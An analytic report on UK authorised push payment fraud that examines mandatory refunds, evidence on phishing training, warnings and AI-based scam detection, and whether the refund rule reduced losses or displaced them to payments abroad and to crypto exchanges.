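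Payment firms also object to the insurance. The Electronic Money Association, a trade body for electronic money and payment firms, argued that refunds pass the cost of fraud back to users through higher fees and don't reduce the underlying crime (EMA, 2022). Users probably would bear the cost, but insurance is meant to spread costs. If British banks had refunded all losses from APP fraud in 2025 and passed on the whole cost, it would have come to roughly £10 per adult, whereas the victim in the £4,000 case would lose the full amount without a refund.

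Small payment firms have a better complaint, because they earn only a thin fee on each transfer, while a large bank can cover refunds from lending and other business. EMA (2023) calculated that a firm earning 1% of each payment would need 100 payments of the same size to recover one refunded loss, and perhaps 1,000 after its other costs. According to Vixio, some respondents to the regulator warned that firms could become insolvent.

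Under the British rule, each firm pays only half, so the association's figures fall to between 50 and 500 payments per scam. If about one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, as the Central Bank of Ireland found, a firm with an average fraud rate would process far more payments than that for each scam. Scam payments are often larger than ordinary ones, which narrows the gap, but the rule should mainly threaten firms that receive many times their share of fraud, and these firms most need a reason to change.

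A small firm could still face one very large claim in its first year. The regulator originally set the maximum refund at £415,000 and reduced it to £85,000 shortly before the rule took effect, partly to protect firms' finances. On the association's more pessimistic assumption, a firm would need about £42.5 million of payments to earn back its half of an £85,000 claim, and more than £200 million for a claim at the original limit. The lower limit makes the scheme safer for small firms but reduces refunds for the victims who lose most.

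The banks also object that they are paying for other companies' failures. For example, a scam may start with a fake advert on a social media site and move to a messaging app, but only the two firms that handled the transfer owe the victim anything. The Electronic Money Association argued that this gives others, such as dating websites, less reason to act. If liability makes firms careful, the objection is sound, because firms without liability will be less careful. But it doesn't justify ending reimbursement by banks, because victims would then bear the loss and the platforms would still have no reason to act.

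British regulators have so far relied on publicity. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) plans to publish figures on the platforms and services that fraudsters use most, and to consult on collecting them every year. The European agreement would go further by making an online platform repay a bank that has refunded a victim, if the platform knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. A scammer could still avoid triggering that liability by replacing each advert after a few hours, before anybody reports it.

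## Do training, warnings and detection tools protect people?

Refunds and payment limits would cost less if fewer people fell for scams, and employers, banks and governments put a lot of effort into teaching people to avoid them. Researchers have tested this teaching most thoroughly at work, where an employer can send thousands of staff a harmless fake email and count who clicks the link. Trials with ordinary consumers are rarer, and most measure what people say they would do.

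### Training at work

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest trials, which covered eight months of test emails to 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital group. The hospital randomly divided the employees into five groups. Those in the control group who clicked on a test link saw only an error message. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw a training page, either static or interactive, with either general advice or advice about the email they had just fallen for.

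Trained staff clicked less often than untrained staff, but by an average of only 1.7 percentage points. The researchers round this to 2% in their list of findings, which is easy to misread as a relative reduction. In relative terms, training cut the odds of a click by 9.5%.

The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about a suspended Outlook account, while 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. About 10% of staff clicked in the first month, and by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once, so a patient attacker could probably fool most of the workforce. The hospital also requires all staff to take a yearly security course, but those who had just completed it clicked about as often as those who were overdue.

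Staff completed only 24% of the training sessions, and more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. People who finished an interactive session were 19% less likely to click on later test emails than people who received one and didn't finish it. This is the study's most hopeful result, but people could close the training page, so those who chose to answer every question were probably more careful than average and might have clicked less even without the training.

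Ho and colleagues give one reason to think that the interactive training itself helped. People who finished a static page also chose to do so, yet they did no better than those who abandoned it. But finishing a static page takes only a click on a button at the bottom, while finishing an interactive one takes some effort, and the people who made that effort may have been unusually careful. Even if the gain were real and everybody finished the training, about a quarter of staff would still click on the vacation email.

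Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, found no significant benefit from training at an American financial technology firm. They compared lectures, lectures with interactive exercises, and no training among 12,511 employees, each of whom then received one test email. Of the trained staff, 10.5% clicked, compared with 9.8% of the untrained staff. As in the hospital, the difficulty of the email made more difference than the training, with 7.0% of recipients clicking on fakes that were easy to spot and 15.0% on hard ones.

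The firm had to train nearly everybody for legal reasons, so the control group had only 462 people. By a rough calculation, that is too few to rule out a reduction of about two percentage points, so the two trials don't contradict each other. Trained staff seemed to do better than untrained staff on the hardest emails and worse on the easiest. This would matter if it held up, because AI-written emails, like the hard ones, have few visible errors and a relevant subject. But the comparison depends on perhaps 170 untrained people who received a hard email, so it needs to be tested in a larger trial.

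An earlier trial suggested that training could even backfire. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of a large company for 15 months. Half saw a voluntary training page whenever they fell for a test email. That half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the other half, and more often went on to do something dangerous, such as entering a password. In a questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. Some may have thought the company had just protected them from a real attack.

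Some people are more likely to click than others. At an American university, staff who had clicked on one test email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for staff who had not. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) found that lasting differences between people explained most of this gap. After they adjusted for those differences, clicking on one email still seemed to raise the chance of clicking on the next by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points, even though every click led to a training page. Because everyone who clicked saw that page, the data cannot separate the effect of the training from the effect of the mistake.

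Where training does help, it may work more by reminding people than by teaching them. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, sent three test emails to 4,554 employees over six weeks. A simple notice about the consequences of failing worked at least as well as the training material, which few people read. Making the most susceptible employees complete the training did not significantly help them. The researchers concluded that people fall for phishing through inattention rather than lack of knowledge. If so, a yearly course is badly timed, since scammers choose when to write or call.

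Alert employees can still protect their colleagues. In the trial by Rozema and Davis, somebody reported the test email before anybody clicked on it in 36% to 55% of cases, which would give a security team the chance to delete the other copies. Training did not clearly raise that share. Reports can also come quickly, and in the 2021 trial about 10% arrived within five minutes. Reports work best against mass emails, because one report can protect thousands of people. They would do less against emails that software has tailored to each recipient, unless the emails share a sender or a link. A bank customer who gets a scam call at home has no colleagues who might have reported the same call.

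### From a click to a payment

These trials all count clicks, but most people who click would not lose money. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, 12.5% of test emails led to a click, but in the campaigns that asked for a password, only 3.0% of emails led to someone submitting one. In the 2021 company trial, 73% of clicks led to a dangerous action. These figures cover only the next step after the click, and nobody knows how many clicks end in a loss.

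The effect of a 1.7-point fall in clicks on losses is therefore unclear. Losses might not change if the people who learn caution would have stopped before paying anyway. They might fall by more than the clicks suggest if training also makes people slower to pay. A test email also leaves out the hardest part of APP fraud for the victim, a caller who can answer her objections. The workplace trials are good evidence that ordinary training barely changes clicking, but much weaker evidence about phone scams.

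*Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* used a somewhat more realistic test, a staged scam on older Americans. Researchers invented a government agency and contacted people about a possible breach of their retirement benefit accounts. Of those contacted, 68.5% did not engage, and 15.1% engaged but seemed to suspect something. The remaining 16.4% engaged without scepticism, and nearly three-quarters of them, or about one in eight of everyone contacted, gave personal information, though not money. Cognition, financial literacy and awareness of scams were all associated with vulnerability, which suggests that teaching might help but doesn't prove it.

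### Teaching consumers

According to *The Scammers' Psychological Warfare*, a review article in *Psychological Science in the Public Interest*, research on which education programmes work is "just emerging". Many trials use a quiz or survey, and these tend to give better results than workplace trials.

*Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026), for example, tested a new training tool on 51 students, who studied for 30 minutes and then answered 25 multiple-choice questions. Such a test shows what people can do when they are concentrating on phishing and expect questions about it. The hospital staff were trying to do their jobs, and many closed the training page immediately.

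*ShieldUp!* (2025) describes a game that teaches players how scammers operate. The researchers showed people five scams and five honest offers before the game, straight after it, and 21 days later. Players became better at recognising scams than people who read general advice or received no training. They also became more suspicious of some genuine offers, such as cashback rewards and shopping discounts, although this had faded by the 21-day test. This drawback matters because a person can avoid every scam by refusing every offer.

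Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021), in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud*, drew a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults and gave some of them a short online lesson on investment fraud. The researchers worried that the lesson would scare people away from investing altogether. According to the published version, it made people less susceptible to fraud but no less willing to invest in general. The effect lasted at least three months, but only among people who received a reminder.

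Six months after the lesson, people who received the reminder were nine percentage points more likely than the control group to answer all five questions in a knowledge test correctly, according to the USC Schaeffer Center, a health policy institute in California. The FINRA Foundation, an American investor education charity, reports that the benefits were concentrated among people with higher cognitive ability and financial literacy. The lesson may therefore have done least for the people who needed it most. The study was a survey experiment, so it measured people's answers about investments, not what they did with their savings.

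Knowledge doesn't always help when a scammer is on the phone. In 2023, callers posing as officials convinced Charlotte Cowles, an American journalist who writes about money, that criminals had stolen her identity. They told her not to speak to anyone, and she handed $50,000 in cash to a stranger.

The best evidence on consumers comes from a trial that observed what victims did. For *Calling All Fraud Fighters!*, Langton, DeLiema and colleagues (2026) worked with the US Postal Inspection Service, which investigates mail fraud. They randomly chose some of 2,253 past victims to receive mailings that warned of further scams and encouraged recipients to resist and report them. The inspectors intercept letters that victims send to known fraudsters, so the researchers could see from the return addresses who had replied to another scam. Over four months, the mailings reduced the share of people who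 replied by five percentage points.

Repeated mailings seem to have worked better than a single letter. An earlier report on the work, *A Fraud Awareness Mail Campaign Significantly Reduces Rates of Revictimization* (DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues, 2024), gave separate results for two versions of the campaign. A single letter cut repeat victimisation by 8.6%, and the same letter followed by five more mailings cut it by 22.4%. If the five-point reduction refers to the longer version, about 22% of unwarned victims replied to another scam, compared with about 17% of those who got all six mailings.

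These results are encouraging, because the letters were cheap and the study measured actual behaviour. But the campaign reached people the authorities already knew were victims, and a personal letter saying that you have paid a fraudster is harder to ignore than a poster. A scam that arrives by post also leaves time to think, so the mailings might do less against a caller who wants the money within the hour. Even with all six mailings, most people who would have replied to another scam still did.

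Phone warnings have shown similar promise. *Effective forewarning requires central route processing* describes an experiment by Scheibe and colleagues in which volunteers from AARP, an American organisation for older people, phoned past fraud victims to warn them. A researcher later called with a mock scam, and people who had been warned were less likely to accept it. A warning about that particular scam produced more outright refusals than a warning about a different one, but its effect faded between two and four weeks after the warning. Banks may therefore have to warn customers every month as scams change.

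The Decision Lab's *Scam warning letters and risky financial transfers* attributes a 75% reduction in risky transfers to letters from Australia's consumer regulator. That probably overstates the letters' effect. The summary gives no comparison with people who received no letter, and some victims would have stopped paying anyway because they had realised they were being scammed or had run out of money.

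The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Uganda IVR Fraud Policy Brief* concludes that campaigns built on tips and warnings make people generally more cautious but do not reliably improve their judgement in the moment, and that the effects fade within months. It recommends teaching people a routine to follow when they receive a suspicious request. That fits the earlier argument for procedures such as calling back, but none of the trials described here tests whether people who have learned to call back do so when a scammer is frightening them.

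### Warnings during a scam

A warning can work well if it arrives before the scammer has won the person's trust. In the 2021 trial, Lain and colleagues marked some test emails with a banner saying the message looked suspicious. Staff who saw no banner clicked 3,964 times, those who saw a short banner clicked 1,427 times, and those whose banner also listed reasons for suspicion clicked 1,289 times. The difference between the two banners was not significant. Dangerous actions also fell by about two-thirds, so the banners were far more effective than any training in the workplace trials.

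However, the researchers knew which emails were fake, so every banner they added was correct. A real email filter would put banners on some genuine emails, and those mistakes would probably cause the same fatigue as false name-check warnings.

Warnings seem to help less once a conversation is under way. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) reports an experiment in which 60 people followed a staged phone scam and rated their suspicion at each stage. Half of them received a single warning, meant to represent a conventional AI scam detector. Their suspicion was about 0.4 points higher on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A trial of this size could miss a moderate benefit, so it does not show that such warnings are useless, but it does suggest that one alert is unlikely to outweigh everything a caller says.

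Bank warnings face the same difficulty, because they usually appear at the end of the scam and callers can explain them away in advance, as they do with name mismatches. No published trial seems to measure how many scam payments these warnings stop. A bank could run one by randomly assigning customers to different warnings and comparing how many payments each group later reported as fraud. It would also need to count the legitimate payments that customers abandoned.

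A trained employee can do more than an on-screen warning, because she can ask questions and notice when the answers sound rehearsed. The most cited evidence is Virginia Tech's 2019 evaluation of BankSafe, an AARP course that teaches bank staff to recognise financial exploitation of older customers. Trained staff saved about 16 times as much money as untrained staff. The figure probably exaggerates the effect, because it depends on the cases that staff reported and the course taught them to report more. It also includes theft by relatives and carers, where the customer may welcome help.

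Employees have a harder task when the customer trusts the scammer, as Barclays found when it phoned Mrs Philipp. Most victims pay through an app, so they never meet an employee. Banks can phone customers whose payments look most dangerous, but there seems to be no published trial of how often such calls succeed. Since banks cannot phone everyone, they could test the calls by phoning a random selection of customers with borderline payments and comparing their losses with those of the others in that group.

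### Recognising cloned voices and AI text

People are poor at recognising cloned voices, even when they know that some of the voices are fake. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played volunteers recordings of real people and AI copies. The volunteers thought that a clone and its original were the same person about 80% of the time. They identified an AI voice as artificial only about 60% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

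Practice does not seem to help people detect fake voices much. In a 2023 experiment by Mai and colleagues with 529 people, listeners detected 73% of fake recordings, and hearing examples of fake speech beforehand improved their results only slightly. Voice software has become much better since then. A customer who answers the phone has no reason to wonder whether the voice is artificial. She also hears it over a phone line while worrying about her savings.

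AI is no easier to detect in text. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), people chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was which. They took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a particular character. In the week-long trial by Gressel and colleagues, nearly all the volunteers believed their AI partner was a person.

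People in the American phishing trial who became suspicious of their email rarely cited the writing. Heiding and colleagues asked participants why they had or had not trusted the email, and the most common reason for suspicion was the sender. The emails came from an unfamiliar domain, but a criminal who has broken into a supplier's account can write from the supplier's real address, which removes that clue. About 40% of people who received an AI-written email said the personal details made them trust it more.

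Even a perfect ability to recognise AI would be of limited use, because honest firms also use AI to write emails and answer phones, and many scammers are human. A customer needs to know whether the caller works for her bank, and whether the voice is human is a poor guide to that.

### Why most alarms are false

Vigilance has a further problem, which is that honest requests vastly outnumber scams. Suppose that one request for money in 1,000 is a scam, and that a careful person notices 90% of scams but also suspects 5% of honest requests. This would be an excellent performance, much better than the volunteers managed with cloned voices. Out of 100,000 requests to people like her, the results would be:

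| | Suspected | Not suspected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest requests | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, less than 2%, would be real. If scams made up one payment in 10,000, the rate the Central Bank of Ireland found, fewer than one alarm in 500 would be real. A person whose suspicions are nearly always wrong has good reason to stop trusting them.

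More training can make false alarms more common. If a course raised the share of scams the careful person noticed to 95% but also made her suspect 7% of honest requests, people like her would catch five more scams and wrongly suspect about 2,000 more honest requests, or 400 extra false alarms for each extra scam caught. Players of *ShieldUp!* also briefly became suspicious of genuine discounts. For half of the alarms to be real, the careful person could suspect only about one honest request in 1,100.

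False alarms do much less harm if the response is a quick check. Ringing the bank takes a customer a few minutes, but if she refuses to pay, she may lose a flat or offend her builder.

Software could screen every message for people without getting tired or frightened. Heiding and colleagues tested this on 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, caught 97.25% of the phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of the legitimate ones. It caught every AI-written email but missed about a fifth of the ordinary phishing emails, which the researchers had expected to be easy to detect.

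The detection rate is high, but 18 honest emails are too few to measure the false-alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flagged 15% of honest emails would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 18. If one email in 1,000 were a scam and Claude wrongly flagged 1% of honest emails, only about 9% of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged 0.1%, about half would be. The researchers would have needed about 3,000 honest emails with no false alarms to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 0.1%.

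The result also depends heavily on the model and the instructions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from the same period, wrongly flagged two of the 18 honest emails and caught only 15% of the AI-written emails from the phishing trial. Models did better when the researchers asked whether an email was suspicious than when they asked what its purpose was, but the direct question produced many false alarms with some models, such as Mistral. Today's models should do better, although scammers can use them too. Claude often gave the sender's address as a reason for suspicion, so an email from a hacked account might have been harder to catch.

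Slow scams are probably even harder for software to detect, because scammers ask for nothing in their early messages. The content filters that Gressel and colleagues tested missed every simulated romance-baiting conversation.

Software would do better if it raised an alarm only in situations where scams are common. Suppose that a bank checks only large payments to new payees that customers make while they are on the phone, and that one in 20 of these is a scam. About half the alarms from a detector with the same 90% and 5% rates would then be correct. The bank could then phone the flagged customers or hold their payments for a day. But it would miss scams that do not fit the pattern, and a scammer who learned the pattern could tell the victim to hang up before paying.

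## Did mandatory reimbursement reduce fraud in the United Kingdom?

Mandatory refunds were meant to give payment providers a reason to stop scams, but the evidence on whether fraud fell after October 2024 is mixed. Frontier Economics, which the Payment Systems Regulator hired to evaluate the refund rule, found that losses to authorised push payment (APP) scams were about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023. But UK Finance's members recorded APP losses of £316 million in the first half of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

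The conflict is partly due to differences in how the two organisations date scams. Losses probably fell in the rule's first year, and the rule was probably part of the reason. Several kinds of scam have been growing again since spring 2025.

### How Frontier measured the change

The rule took effect for almost the whole market on the same day, so there was no unaffected group of firms to compare with the rest. Frontier Economics also decided that no other country was similar enough for comparison. It instead used contribution analysis, which sets out the steps by which a policy should work, looks for evidence of each step, and considers what else could explain the result. In this case, firms were expected to face a new cost, tighten their controls and so let fewer scams through. The evidence came from a compulsory data request to 23 providers, a voluntary survey with 15 responses, and 25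 interviews, 11 of them with payment providers.

The main estimate uses monthly figures from 19 providers that handle 95% of Faster Payments, scaled up to the whole market. Frontier dated each scam by when the victim paid and counted only those reported within six months. Without that limit, the figures would understate fraud in recent months, because victims from 2023 had had two years to notice the fraud and victims from 2025 only a few months. Scams reported within six months account for 80% of the known losses from April to December 2023.

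The data for the end of the series are probably incomplete, because firms supplied them between December 2025 and February 2026, less than six months after the September 2025 scams. This would make the fall look slightly larger than it was.

Frontier then divided the 30 months of data into three periods. April to December 2023 came before the policy, and January to September 2024 was a transition, when firms knew the final rules and could prepare. October 2024 to September 2025 was the first year of the rule. It fitted this equation to the monthly losses:

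losses = a + b₁ × transition + b₂ × after + seasonal terms + error

"Transition" equals 1 in the transition months and 0 in all others, and "after" equals 1 in the rule's first year and 0 in all other months. So *a* is the typical monthly loss before the policy, and b₂ is the change once the rule was in force. Frontier estimated b₂ as a fall of £6.1 million a month, or £73 million a year. This is a 21% fall, so *a* must be about £29 million.

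The seasonal terms matter because losses peak every summer, and June to September make up four of the nine months before the policy but only four of the twelve after it. A plain comparison of averages would therefore exaggerate the fall. Leaving the terms out raises the estimate to £7.7 million a month. Moving the start of the transition three months earlier or later gives £7.0 million or £5.5 million respectively, so the fall is not an artefact of one choice of dates, and Frontier's version is fairly cautious.

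### What happened to scams in the first year

Losses also fell from £181 to £116 for every £1 million sent. This 36% drop is larger than the 21% fall in total losses because people and businesses sent more over Faster Payments. The 21% figure is the better guide to how much victims lost, because growth in legitimate payments lowers the rate even if just as many people are deceived.

The number of scam payments fell less, from about 39,600 a month before the policy to 34,700 after October 2024. The monthly total then began rising in April 2025 and reached 44,600 in June, above its 2023 peak.

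Frontier attributes much of the rebound to low-value scams. Since the rule began, payments have risen by more than 10% in purchase scams and to about two and a half times their earlier level in advance fee scams, where the victim pays a deposit or fee for something that never arrives. Some victims also made more payments each. Providers reported that after they tightened checks on large transfers, fraudsters told victims to split the money into smaller ones. The average scam involved 1.7 payments over the whole period but two in July 2025.

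Impersonation, romance and invoice scams fell in value, purchase scams stayed close to their 2023 level, and advance fee scams grew. This is roughly what one would expect if banks had become better at noticing large, unusual payments. A £60 payment for concert tickets gives a bank little reason for suspicion, and one provider described prevention of such scams as "almost non-existent".

The fall also varied widely between providers. Before the policy, the providers with the worst records received 25 to 40 times as much scam money, relative to everything paid into their accounts, as those with the best. The five providers with the highest rates of scam money received then cut those rates by 52% to 94%. Among the five with the lowest rates, the largest cut was 23%, and some made no cut. For scam money sent, the five providers with the highest rates cut them by 43% to 88%, while changes at the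 five with the lowest ranged from a 36% cut to a 64% increase.

### Did the refund rule cause the fall?

Frontier concludes that the rule caused at least part of the fall, because fraud fell most at the firms with the most to lose from paying refunds. The Payment Systems Regulator went further when it published the evaluation in July 2026, saying that losses had fallen by £73 million a year "due to the policy". The regression cannot support that wording, because b₂ would also include the effect of anything else that changed in the same months. It shows only that losses were lower after October 2024 than in 2023 and that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

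In the month the refund rule took effect, banks also gained the power to hold suspicious payments for longer, and the last of the smaller providers reached their deadline to offer name checks. Frontier thinks most of the benefit from name checks came earlier, because the largest banks already had them and covered about 90% of transactions. That argument is reasonable for the market as a whole, but weaker for the small providers with the worst inbound fraud, where the biggest improvements occurred.

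Some of the decline was also under way before the policy. British cases of bank and police impersonation had been falling since 2021, and total consumer losses to APP scams fell from £485 million in 2022 to £460 million in 2023, before the regulator had settled the final rules. Frontier had only nine months of pre-policy data, so it could not estimate and project a trend. For its £73 million estimate, it assumed that losses would have stayed at their 2023 level without the policy.

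The pattern across firms has a similar weakness, because a firm with an unusually bad year tends to do better the next year whatever the rules are. If a gang opened dozens of mule accounts at one small provider in the summer of 2023 and moved elsewhere a year later, the provider's fraud rate would fall sharply, and the refund rule would appear to have worked especially well there. Frontier made this problem worse by measuring each firm's starting point and its improvement from the same 2023 figures. It could reduce the problem by ranking firms on their 2022 fraud rates, which the regulator has published for the largest banks and the worst-affected smaller firms, and then measuring the change from 2023.

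I doubt that luck explains most of it, though.

Rates at some firms were 25 to 40 times those at others, probably because of lasting differences in how carefully firms vetted accounts. All five of the worst firms at least halved their rates.

The interviews also suggest that the rule led firms to strengthen their fraud controls. One firm that had not signed the earlier voluntary code said the prospect of paying refunds led its chief executive to order a review of its controls, and called the rule "the main driver behind the investment". The firm added new detection models, holds on risky payments and closer monitoring of incoming money, and its losses were about half what it had forecast. Banks that had signed the code, and so already refunded many victims, mostly said the rule had sped up existing plans. The theory predicts this difference. Firms might have wanted to please the regulator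 that commissioned the study, but many had opposed the rule and gained little by praising it.

The success of a fraud control doesn't always show that the refund rule worked. A bank that had followed the voluntary code added a notice to its app showing whether it was really phoning the customer at that moment. The notice and new detection rules together cut reports of bank impersonation scams by more than 70%. In the £4,000 case, the customer could have checked the app and seen that the call was not from her bank. But the bank already had good reasons to build the feature, so the refund rule may have made little difference.

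The largest unknown is what would have happened without the rule. Frontier argues that its estimate is conservative because fraud would probably have grown as more payments moved online and AI gave fraudsters better tools. If losses would otherwise have risen by 10%, the rule and the changes that came with it prevented about £108 million a year rather than £73 million. If losses would have fallen by another 10% anyway, the figure is about £38 million. Evidence that scams have become cheaper to run and more persuasive makes growth the better guess, but nobody has measured how much AI added to British losses in 2024 or 2025.

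### Why UK Finance's figures went up

UK Finance counts a loss when the bank closes the victim's claim, which can be long after the payment. Suppose a man puts £20,000 into a fake investment fund in June 2024, realises in December 2025 that it does not exist, and has his claim closed in January 2026. UK Finance counts the £20,000 in 2026. Frontier dates the scam to June 2024 in its data, but leaves it out of the main estimate because he took more than six months to report it.

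Such delays are common in investment scams. Refundee, a firm that represents victims, told Frontier that victims in its 594 investment cases took an average of about 18 months to report the scam. People who hire a claims firm may have slower and more complicated cases than most, so 18 months is probably near the top of the range. If it were typical, an investment claim closed in the spring of 2026 would concern a scam from around the time the refund rule began.

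Losses to investment scams grew by 40% to £221.5 million in 2025, driving the 19% increase in total APP losses that year, according to Payment Expert (2026). In the first half of 2026 these scams cost victims £126.3 million, up from £97.7 million in the first half of 2025 (PYMNTS, *Authorized Push Payment Fraud Losses in UK Rise 12%*). This rise was about half of the total increase in APP losses between the two periods. Much of this money may have left victims' accounts before October 2024.

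The other half of the increase is harder to explain by when the scams took place. Advance fee losses rose by 73% to £34 million, accounting for about a quarter of the increase, and the number of such cases more than doubled. Without investment scams, APP losses still rose by roughly 19%, from about £160 million to £190 million. The number of cases rose by 25% to 138,345, and about 69% of them were purchase scams. Buyers usually know within weeks that their goods haven't arrived, so most of those cases must be recent.

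Frontier sorted its own data by the date of the victim's claim and compared them with UK Finance's figures, excluding investment scams. Both rose by about a fifth between the second half of 2023 and the second half of 2025. Frontier treats the match as reassuring, and it does suggest that firms gave both organisations similar data. But it also makes the conflict harder to explain, because excluding investment scams, the slowest type, should have removed most of the effect of how cases are dated.

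Suppose that scams in a typical month of 2023 cost £100, of which victims reported £80 within six months and £20 later. If the amount reported within six months fell by 21%, to about £63, total claims could rise to £120 only if the amount reported later grew from £20 to £57. Late claims for romance scams and other old losses seem unlikely to have nearly tripled.

The different periods explain some of the gap. Frontier's 21% averages a year that began with a sharp drop in scam payments and ended with a rebound, while the comparison by claim date ends after the rebound. Victims may also have become more willing to claim. In a January 2025 survey of 1,509 people for the regulator, only 24% knew about the refund rule, and about half of recent victims had tried to get their money back. If publicity has since persuaded more people to report small losses, UK Finance's totals would rise even without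 more fraud. Frontier found no firm evidence for or against this.

Differences in coverage matter less. UK Finance's total includes payments outside the refund rule, such as transfers abroad and within the same bank, where Which? thought the 2025 rise was especially sharp. But domestic consumer losses over Faster Payments, the category closest to Frontier's, also rose by 20% in 2025, from £384 million to £461 million.

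| Measure | Dated by | Periods compared | Change in losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, scams reported within six months | Payment | April–December 2023 to October 2024–September 2025 | 21% lower |
| Frontier, same data sorted by claim | Victim's claim | Second half of 2023 to second half of 2025 | 20% higher |
| UK Finance, without investment scams | Closure of claim | Second half of 2023 to second half of 2025 | 21% higher |
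| UK Finance, all APP fraud | Closure of claim | First half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | 22% higher |
| UK Finance, without investment scams | Closure of claim | First half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | About 19% higher |

Frontier's series ends in September 2025, so it cannot show whether the losses of early 2026 came from new scams. The regulator could resolve most of this uncertainty by asking the same providers for another year of data, sorted by payment date and split by type of scam. By late 2026, most victims of investment scams from the rule's first months should also have come forward.

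Until then, Frontier's estimate for those slower scams is the least reliable part of its evaluation. Frontier suggests that the annual saving would be £91 million if they fell as much as the others, and argues that firms have the strongest incentive to stop the largest losses. But many investment scams pass through the victim's own account at a cryptocurrency exchange, which the rule does not cover, so firms may lack that incentive where the losses are greatest.

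### How much victims got back

The evidence on refunds is much firmer. Frontier estimates that providers refunded 54% of APP losses before the rule and 65% after it, an increase worth about £39 million a year to victims. UK Finance's figures are fairly similar. Its members returned 62% of losses (£159.2 million) in the first half of 2025, according to Credit Connect's *£629.3m stolen by fraudsters in 2025* (2025), and 65% (£205.7 million) in the first half of 2026.

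The percentages from UK Finance and the Payment Systems Regulator are higher than Frontier's 65% because they leave out claims that the rule does not cover. UK Finance gives 88% for covered losses in the first year. The regulator said in July 2026 that firms were refunding 97% of covered claims, but did not specify whether this was by number or by value. These figures show how reliably the rule protects victims who qualify. Frontier's 65% better measures the rule's effect on victims as a whole because it uses the same definition of a loss before and after. The regulator's total for refunds over 18 months, £316 million, happens to equal APP losses in the first half of 2026 but is unrelated to them.

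A victim's chances still depend on where she banks. Firms that had signed the voluntary code refunded between 48% and 94% of losses, and the others between 21% and 45%. Some of the gap reflects record-keeping, and some reflects customers who lost money in ways the rule leaves out. But firms also make different choices:

- The firms outside the code charged the optional excess in 93% of cases, compared with 53% for signatories. On a £200 purchase scam, the full £100 takes half the refund.
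- Firms classed anywhere from 2% to 38% of claimants as vulnerable, which spares them the excess.
- Signatories refunded 37% of the money above the £85,000 limit on average, though the rule did not oblige them to. Some refunded nearly all of it and others nothing.

Firms also have to decide whether a claim involves a scam or a civil dispute. For every £100 of confirmed APP losses, they rejected £16 of claims as civil disputes. Nobody recorded these rejections consistently before the rule, so it is unclear whether more customers now present ordinary disputes as fraud or firms have become more likely to classify fraud as a dispute. At four firms outside the code, between 4% and 13% of claims led to a complaint to the ombudsman, compared with 1% to 2% at most other firms.

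The regulator plans a consultation in December 2026 that is meant to make firms apply the rule more consistently, but that would not help victims who discover a scam after the 13-month reporting deadline. If Refundee's average of 18 months is anywhere near typical, many people with the largest losses will miss that deadline. Frontier could not measure how many because its data covered only the rule's first 12 months.

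## Do payment rules move fraud or make customers careless?

In Britain, some fraud probably moved to payments that the refund rule does not cover, even if the rule caused the 21% fall in scam losses. There is little sign so far that refunds have made customers there careless, as critics say they do. Critics also object to the cost of the controls, which is smaller than the savings on a simple count but about equal to them on a stricter one.

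### Payments abroad and to crypto exchanges

Displacement means that fraud moves from a protected payment route to a less protected one. If British banks keep freezing a scammer's mule accounts, he can tell the customer in the £4,000 case that her "safe account" is in another country. The rest of the call is the same, but she loses her right to a refund by sending the money abroad.

Frontier Economics estimates that personal customers' losses to scams involving payments abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, and that cases rose from 3,200 to 11,900. Scam payments to crypto exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million over the same period. The increase in payments abroad is better evidence of displacement, although the crypto increase is larger in pounds.

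Timing is the main reason to suspect that fraud moved to payments abroad more than to crypto exchanges. Losses on payments abroad were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023 and rose sharply from 2024, when firms were tightening their controls on domestic payments. Losses through crypto exchanges were already growing in spring 2023, before the regulator had finalised the rules, and more people were buying crypto anyway. Their growth sped up in the first nine months of 2024, while firms were preparing for the rule, which fits displacement. But they fell slightly after October 2024, when scammers had the most reason to avoid covered payments.

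The 21% figure already includes much of the crypto increase, because many firms count payments to exchanges in the scam data they gave Frontier. Subtracting that part from the measured fall would count it twice. A few firms left these payments out, so some of the increase should be subtracted, but nobody knows how much. The crypto estimate is also rough, since it is scaled up from the answers of 13 firms with a little over half of the market.

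The figure for payments abroad has weaknesses too. UK Finance counts losses in the year a claim closes, so some of the 2025 losses come from earlier scams. That cannot explain most of the increase, because personal losses to all APP fraud, dated the same way, rose by only about a third between 2023 and 2025, from £376 million to £500 million, while losses on payments abroad nearly tripled. There are no reliable figures for legitimate payments abroad in those years, so part of the increase may reflect more foreign payments overall.

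Frontier measured a fall in domestic fraud of £73 million a year. If the refund rule caused the whole £39 million increase abroad, just over half of the fall was fraud that moved abroad, and the remaining £34 million was fraud that stopped. The share that moved is probably smaller, because some scams abroad would have increased without the rule.

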